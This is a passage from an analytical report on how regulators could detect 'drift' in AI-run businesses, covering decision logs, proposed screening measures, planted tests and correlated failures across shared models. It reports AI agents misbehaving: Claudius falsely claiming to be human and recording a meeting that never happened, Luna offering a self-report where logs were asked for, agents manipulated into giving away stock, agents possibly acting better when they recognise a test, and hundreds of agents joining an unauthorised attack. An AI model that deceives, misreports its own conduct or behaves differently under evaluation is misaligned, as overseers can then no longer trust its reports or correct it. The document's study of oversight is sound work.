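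Transaction records reach regulators sooner. Italy has required most businesses to send their invoices through a government system since 2019, so its tax authority sees individual sales at unlisted companies soon after they happen. Willison (2026) reports that the café also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Invoices would have shown the egg and tomato purchases, but not why the agent made them or who approved them.

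A supervisor of an AI-run firm needs decision logs that don't depend on the agent's own account. After the AI agent Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. *On Running a Real Business* reports that when people online asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones at Andon Market, the agent Luna replied with a self-report, giving a few examples and claiming that most decisions "happen without human input". A usable log would come from the software around the agent, which can record each message, payment and tool use regardless of what the agent later writes.

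Changes to instructions belong in the log too, because small changes had large effects in the experiments. Anthropic corrected several of its agents' bad habits with firmer instructions. But customers also affected how the agents behaved without changing the official instructions, and a log of formal changes alone would have missed this. One customer persuaded an Andon agent to put trust and business scores in every message, and the agent then seemed to prioritize the scores over profit.

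*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures: identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It also considers what they would mean for privacy and the concentration of power. If a register linked each identifier to a responsible company, a supervisor would know which firms to watch, and a bank could see when both sides of a payment were AI-run. The hardest cases are agents that people run on their own computers, because there is no central provider to keep the logs.

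Developers and operators already monitor agents. Andon's staff could read almost every customer conversation at seven machines, but they could not keep up with everything the agents wrote, including their reasoning and messages to each other, so the company uses other AI models as overseers. Some read short, overlapping stretches of messages in real time, and a reasoning model reviews longer stretches afterwards. Andon says the real-time models often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth because they see too little context. Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, works on a much larger scale. A model summarises conversations and analysts see only grouped results, which protects users but would hide a single firm whose behaviour was drifting.

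Operators turn to machines because there is too much text for people to read. Suppose a firm's agents write 150,000 words a day, or about 200,000 tokens, the units of text that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need ten hours to read it. For 5,000 such firms, a model priced at $1 per million tokens could read everything for about $365,000 a year. Checking false alarms would cost more. If the model reads in blocks of 4,000 tokens and wrongly flags one block in 10,000, staff get 25 false alarms a day, or about 9,100 a year, nearly three times the number of annual-report reviews that SEC staff complete.

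### Proposed measures of drift

A screen needs numbers it can compare across firms. The measures below are proposals, and nobody appears to have tested them on real companies.

| Proposed measure | Calculation | Innocent explanation or blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Human reversals | Decisions reversed ÷ decisions checked | Falls if people check only easy cases |
| Human prompts | Times people had to start an action that the agent should have taken | Rises with careful supervision |
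| Spending outside the mandate | Spending in categories or amounts the owners did not allow ÷ all spending | Depends on a clear written mandate |
| Payments to other AI-run firms | Payments to firms on the register ÷ all payments | They may be the cheapest suppliers |
| Unapproved instruction changes | Changes no human signed ÷ all changes | Misses changes made in conversation |
| Value given away | (Discounts + refunds + credits + free goods) ÷ sales | Rises after a product recall |

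For the first measure, a supervisor should collect the number of decisions managers checked as well as the number they reversed. Suppose agents at two firms each make 5,000 decisions a month. Managers at the first firm check 500 at random and reverse 10, while managers at the second check 50 at random and reverse 1. The second firm has a tenth as many reversals, but managers at both reversed 2 per cent of the decisions they checked, so the agents at each firm probably made about 100 bad decisions. That would leave about 90 uncorrected at the first firm and about 99 at the second.

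Andon Market shows why recording reversals is not enough. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna did not apply the attendance policy it had written months earlier. Andon's staff asked Luna to look up the policy and assess the worker. Luna recommended dismissal, which the staff reviewed and carried out. A log of reversals would show only a sensible recommendation that humans accepted, so a count of prompts is also needed to show that Luna made it after the staff stepped in.

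Spending outside the mandate can be measured only if the owners have written down what the agent may do. Claudius was free to sell more than snacks, so buying metal cubes was a bad purchase but within its mandate. The job offer was outside the mandate, but a measure based on spending would not have counted it because nobody was paid. The measure needs to include offers and promises as well as payments.

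The argument for tracking payments between AI-run firms is that there may be no human on either side of the deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold goods for Anthropic employees with no human approval once trading began. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports 186 deals among 69 people, who did not notice when a weaker model had served them worse. If owners can't tell that their agent is getting poor terms, they won't report it. If these payments rose from 5 to 40 per cent of a firm's spending, a reviewer would at least have a reason to ask who had agreed the prices.

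The last measure adds four things together because discounts fell by 80 per cent under Claudius's chief executive while refunds tripled. A supervisor that tracked only discounts would have missed the rise in refunds.

Most of these measures also need a standard for what is normal. The obvious standard is the firm's peers, but the comparison fails if they all run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

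### Labels from planted tests

Fraud researchers have AAERs, however incomplete, but no one has ever brought an enforcement case for drift. Incident databases are a poor substitute so far. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on the Stockholm café, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026). According to its machine-written summary, no direct harm has yet occurred, but the explanation of its classification states that the system directly led to violations of labour rights. A model trained on such entries would learn from contradictory labels.

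A supervisor could make its own labels. A tester might pose as a supplier and offer an AI-run firm a deal that its mandate forbids, then record whether the agent accepts and whether the firm's measures change. Or the supervisor could build a simulated firm, alter its instructions so that it drifts in a known way, and see whether the screen ranks it near the top. In a simulation, the tester can read every message, so no drift stays hidden and gets mislabeled.

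Tests designed in advance are limited to what the tester imagined. Few testers would have thought of a 1958 law against onion futures, or predicted that a vote on the chief executive agent's name would end with Claudius announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive. These failures came from hundreds of people improvising. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that Wall Street Journal reporters, given control of a similar machine, talked it into giving away its whole stock.

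Suppose a screen catches 90 per cent of planted cases, and 100 real firms are drifting. If 60 of them resemble the planted cases, the screen catches 54 of those. If it catches only a tenth of the other 40, that adds 4. The real detection rate is then 58 per cent, and a regulator could not learn this from the planted results.

Agents may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Andon worries about this and says it may move its systems to less hostile settings if models become aware of how unusual their situation is. A supervisor could reduce the problem by planting tests in ordinary business, using real orders and real money, but these would take up the time of honest firms and their staff.

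### Who could demand the records

The SEC can decide which records brokers and investment advisers must keep, and can inspect them without suspecting wrongdoing. It has no routine access to the internal records of an ordinary listed company, and little authority over an unlisted one that sells no securities to the public. American tax authorities can demand books from any business, but only for tax purposes. A new supervisor would therefore need a statute. The statute would have to let firms contest a demand for records before complying, because in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand without that chance.

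The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and businesses that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Systems that recruit staff or decide on dismissals generally count as high-risk, so the law could cover the café's AI manager because it hires staff. The law would not clearly cover an agent that only bought stock and set prices.

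A supervisor might find it easier to collect logs from the platforms than from each firm. If thousands of firms run on Pion or a similar platform, its operator already holds their logs, and Andon calls automated monitoring its highest priority. A single law could require these operators to keep logs in a common format. But the operators would be reporting on firms that pay them.

Logs are far more intrusive than accounts. Luna ran its shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, so a full record would show when staff were late and include customers' messages and perhaps their faces. It would also contain supplier prices and the instructions that make one firm's agents better than another's, which a leak could expose to competitors.

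As a compromise, firms could send only the measures each month and keep the logs themselves. To make later tampering detectable, the software could send the supervisor a daily cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the log and changes if anyone alters an entry. The supervisor would then inspect the logs of flagged firms and a few others chosen at random. A matching hash shows that nobody has edited the log since that day, but not that the entries were complete when the software made them.

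### Inspecting the AI instead

Some would object that screening is the wrong tool for AI-run firms. Regulators screen filings because they can't read a finance chief's mind or test how she responds to a thousand temptations. They could run those tests on a copy of an AI system in an afternoon. Such tests have already led to repairs, since Anthropic used Andon's findings on collusion and deception when it trained Opus 4.8, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*. Unlike screening firms one at a time, repairing a model affects every firm that uses it.

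The objection is strong where the fault lies in the model, but much of what went wrong in the experiments depended on the firm's instructions, stored notes and tools, and on the people who talked to it. Anthropic had the records of Claudius's identity confusion but could not say what triggered it. It also concluded that simulations "only get you so far". An inspector would need to copy the whole setup, including its memory, and the model may belong to a developer that the firm pays for access.

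Inspection capacity is also limited. If one person needs two weeks to examine a firm's system, a team of 20 could inspect about 500 firms a year, and inspecting 5,000 firms would take ten years. The team could test the few underlying models directly and use a screen to choose most of the firms to inspect, picking the rest at random. Each inspection would produce a label based on what the firm had done, which planted tests can't supply.

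## Finding drift when many firms run on the same model

A peer comparison like the AQM's works only if most of the peers behave normally. If many AI-run firms use the same model, one fault in it can change them all in the same way, so that no firm looks unusual. The AQM's allowance for "the contemporaneous attributes of that pack," which Lewis presented as a strength, also hides any fault that the whole pack shares.

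### A thousand firms

Suppose 1,000 AI-run firms pay an average of 10 per cent of their revenue to other AI-run firms. This share is one of the measures of drift proposed earlier. Its standard deviation is 2 points, so about two-thirds of the firms pay between 8 and 12 per cent. A supervisor flags any firm more than three standard deviations above the average, which at first means above 16 per cent. That threshold flags about one firm by chance.

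Then the agents at ten firms begin to favour other AI-run suppliers, and these firms' payments rise by 8 points to about 18 per cent. That is four standard deviations above the old average, or 3.7 once the supervisor recalculates the average and standard deviation with the ten firms included. The table shows what happens as more firms do the same.

| Firms that moved | Average of all firms | Standard deviation | Typical moved firm, in deviations above average | Moved firms flagged |
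|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1% | 2.2 | 3.7 | 8 |
| 50 | 10.4% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 21 |
| 100 | 10.8% | 3.1 | 2.3 | 14 |
| 250 | 12.0% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 500 | 14.0% | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

As more firms drift, the number of flags rises at first and then falls, even though the problem keeps growing. Once every firm has drifted, the screen flags one firm by chance, as it did before the drift began.

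A ranked list stays useful for longer as more firms drift. With 250 drifting firms, the ten highest scores would all belong to drifting firms, but staff could not tell from the ranking that there were 240 more. Replacing the average with the median also helps, until more than half of the firms have drifted and the median firm is one of them.

### Holding the baseline still

The obvious solution is to stop recalculating the average and standard deviation. The supervisor sets them at 10 per cent and 2 points, using figures from a year it considers normal, and keeps the cut-off at 16 per cent. If all 1,000 firms then move up by 8 points, the screen flags about 840 of them.

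The cut-off also flags firms in a recession. If a firm with revenue of $5 million pays $500,000 to AI-run suppliers under contracts it can't cancel, those payments are 10 per cent of its revenue. If its revenue falls by a fifth, they are 12.5 per cent. If every firm's revenue falls by a fifth, about 80 firms cross the cut-off. If every firm's revenue halves, the typical share is 20 per cent and about 840 firms cross it, the same number as in the drift case, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

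Measuring the payments in dollars would separate these two cases, because the payments stay at $500,000 in the recession and rise to $900,000 under drift. It would not help when a firm's suppliers gradually switch to AI. If its bookkeeper and delivery company hand their own operations to AI, the firm's payments to AI-run firms go up even though it buys exactly what it bought before. The fixed baseline would therefore produce more false alarms as AI-run firms become more common.

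### Evidence that models fail together

Firms may make the same mistakes even when they use different models, though firms on the same model won't behave identically, because their instructions, tools and customers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes between models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers already collected for two public rankings. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Two models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, as did two accurate models from different companies.

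Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option attracts 80 per cent of the models that err and the other two attract 10 per cent each, two unrelated models that both err will agree 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66 per cent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with a baseline estimated from the other models' errors on the same question. The cause of the agreement matters to a supervisor more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. If models fail together because the question is misleading, switching to another supplier won't help.

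Nearly all models can make the same mistake. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models attempted more than 12,000 problems, and all of them got the same 160 wrong. On one problem, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, but it used only 46 questions and describes the result as exploratory.

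Kim and colleagues tested models on a task closer to business use than exam questions. They had 20 models rate real CVs against job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model and job description, all would interview the same people and 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview.

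In the same simulation, shared models also had benefits. Firms hired best when each used a recent model, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. When all firms used one model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, since they had more offers to choose from.

There is also evidence that AI leaves important choices varied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied entries to Kaggle data-science contests. AI assistants had standardised the style of the code and spread arbitrary defaults, such as 42 as the starting point for random draws, but people still chose how to approach the problems, and their approaches stayed diverse. The paper predicts more convergence where people also delegate strategy to AI, as the owner of an AI-run firm does.

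Markets may make firms' behaviour diverge again. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models act for the shippers. The models made extremely similar choices on the first day. How long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did. If everyone picks the same haulier, it runs out of capacity or raises its price. The study also cites an experiment in which people learned to differ when they were rewarded for it, while language models stayed as similar as before.

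Agents can also converge by communicating. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of agents had joined in one unauthorised attack.

### What financial authorities have warned about

Bank regulators had reason to consider the risks of shared models before AI-run firms became common. In the April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that shared weaknesses in AI models could lead firms to misprice credit, and that AI-based trading could make their positions increasingly correlated. More generally, the committee argued that firms' collective behaviour can be dangerous even when supervisors manage the risks at each firm well.

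In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described vulnerabilities that arise when financial institutions rely on a few AI suppliers. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the board as calling market correlations and dependence on suppliers "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because of limited data.

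Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. But she expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". The Bank is working with authorities in other countries to simulate when AI trading agents might herd, that is, all buy or sell together.

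The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe a problem similar to that of the 1,000 firms. Members of the consortium, an industry group hosted by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, distinguish an outage at a supplier, which could spread within minutes, from correlated errors that build up gradually and may become apparent only "through cross-firm comparison". Such a comparison can reveal the errors if they reach some firms before others, but it shows nothing in the case in the last row of the table.

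### Comparing AI-run firms with human-run ones

Human-run firms go through the same recessions as AI-run firms. If payments to AI-run suppliers rise from 10 to 12.5 per cent of revenue at human-run firms and from 10 to 22.5 per cent at AI-run firms, the supervisor can attribute 2.5 points of the AI-run firms' increase to the recession and look for the cause of the other 10.

This comparison works only while there are enough similar human-run firms. Once most cafés in a city run on AI, the few that don't may be expensive or old-fashioned ones whose costs behave differently. Human managers may also ask the same models for advice. The Kaggle contestants were people, and the assistants' defaults still became common in their code. If human managers accept an assistant's choice of supplier as readily, both groups will drift and the gap between them will understate the drift.

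### Keeping an unchanged reference model

A supervisor could keep a frozen copy of a model it has examined and run that copy on the same decisions the firms' agents faced. Suppose the logs contain 10,000 purchases, and the current model chose an AI-run supplier in 1,800 of them while the frozen copy would have done so in 1,000. A recession can't explain the gap, because both models had the same information about prices and sales.

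But a gap between the frozen model and a newer one may also mean that the newer model is better. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark another's answers, the judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. It overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same error. A frozen model will usually be older than the one it checks, so it would flag some improvements as drift.

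The shared errors are more worrying. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. If a developer builds its new model on the old one, a fault present in both will produce no gap between their answers. Comparison with the frozen copy also won't reveal options that have disappeared. If the firm stopped asking human-run suppliers for quotes a year ago, both models will choose from a list that earlier drift has shortened.

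### Grouping firms by model supplier

If 500 of the 1,000 firms use model A and the rest use others, the supervisor can compare the two groups' averages. Chance alone would typically make them differ by only about 0.13 points. A rise of half a point among the users of model A would stand out, although at any single firm it would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation of 2 points. This is the cheapest of the remedies, and it detects shifts too small for any firm-by-firm screen to find.

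It fails if the suppliers' models share the fault, and the evidence on accurate models makes this plausible. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points in the set of 71 models and 7 points in the set of 349. The supplier's name can also mislead. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. The supervisor would need to know which underlying model each firm uses, and a firm that buys its agents through a platform may not know.

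A regulator might prefer to prevent the problem by requiring firms to use different models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about the same person, so some variety may not reduce accuracy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that several algorithms give better information than one, provided that the one is no better than each of the others. If one model is clearly safer than the rest, a rule that forced half of the firms to stop using it could do more harm than the correlation it removed.

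### Watching for changes over time

A supervisor can also track the average with a cumulative sum, a standard way to detect slow change. Each month the supervisor takes the average, subtracts the baseline of 10 and an allowance of 0.5 for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. If the average rises by 0.2 points a month, the total passes an alarm level of 3 in the eighth month, when the average is 11.6 per cent. At that rate the average would take 40 months to reach 18 per cent.

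The alarm shows when the change happened, but not what caused it. A recession, a new tax or the spread of AI among suppliers would also set it off. A fault present in the model from the start never would.

Developers could make the cause much clearer by releasing updates in stages. If 100 of the 1,000 firms, chosen at random, got the update a month early, their average would typically differ from the others' by about 0.2 points by chance, so even a one-point rise would be hard to dismiss. The recession would affect both groups equally. But this comparison would miss behaviour that takes more than a month to develop, or that appears only when most of an agent's trading partners have the same update.

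### Totals for the whole economy

A shift shows up in totals even when all the firms change together, because totals don't depend on comparing firms. If each of the 1,000 firms has revenue of $5 million, their combined payments to AI-run firms rise from $500 million a year to $900 million after the shift.

But the total would be the same if there were 1,800 firms and each still paid 10 per cent. The supervisor would have to count AI-run firms accurately to tell growth in the number of firms from drift, and that requires the kind of register discussed in the last section. The total also doesn't show which firms to inspect, and it can stay flat if half the firms move up and half move down.

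Measuring spending outside the mandate has an advantage here because it compares each firm with its owners' written instructions instead of with other firms. If every mandate capped payments to AI-run suppliers at 12 per cent, a general rise to 18 per cent would put nearly all the firms in breach. A recession would at least give owners a reason to reconsider the cap. But the comparison would be of little use if the owners had asked the same model to draft their mandates.

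### Speed

The SEC's Accounting Quality Model (AQM) could score a filing within a day, but the Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release (AAER) that would confirm the score comes about five years after the fraud. That delay is tolerable when managers commit fraud one company at a time, but a developer that changes a model it hosts can affect every firm that uses it on the same day.

In the example, the move from 10 to 18 per cent redirects $400 million a year. If firms report their measures monthly, about $33 million will have gone to different suppliers before the supervisor has a full month of data. Over five years, the total would be $2 billion. Not all of that would be a loss, since the suppliers deliver something in return, but a screen that could detect the fault only after labels arrived would be useless.

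The shared model also makes repair faster. A developer corrects all 1,000 firms at once by restoring the previous version, while an enforcement division would need to bring 1,000 cases. Switching the model off would also be quick, but it would leave the firms with no one to run them. In February, some members of the Bank of England's consortium raised a similar concern that kill switches could disrupt critical functions.

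### Who would have to act

An owner can change models but sees only one firm, whose payments look ordinary beside those of competitors running on the same model. A reviewer can compare firms but writes to them one at a time, and would have to send 1,000 letters and get the same answer to each. The developer could withdraw the update and a platform could hold it back, so a supervisor would need authority over them as well as over the firms.

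Britain has part of this authority for finance. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", and the Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee its services to the financial sector. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the first four designations in July. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reported five more, BlackRock, Bloomberg and three smaller suppliers, which brought the total to nine. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, although the Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026.

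Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote in September that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention must come first", ahead of new rules, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*. A staged release with a tested way back to the old version would be one such point, and developers could offer it without a statute.

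The existing regime may not fit the problem. Breeden's letter says an AI supplier could qualify if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. That describes an outage, and less clearly covers a model that runs without interruption but causes every customer to make the same mistake. The regime also doesn't cover AI suppliers whose customers are shops and cafés.
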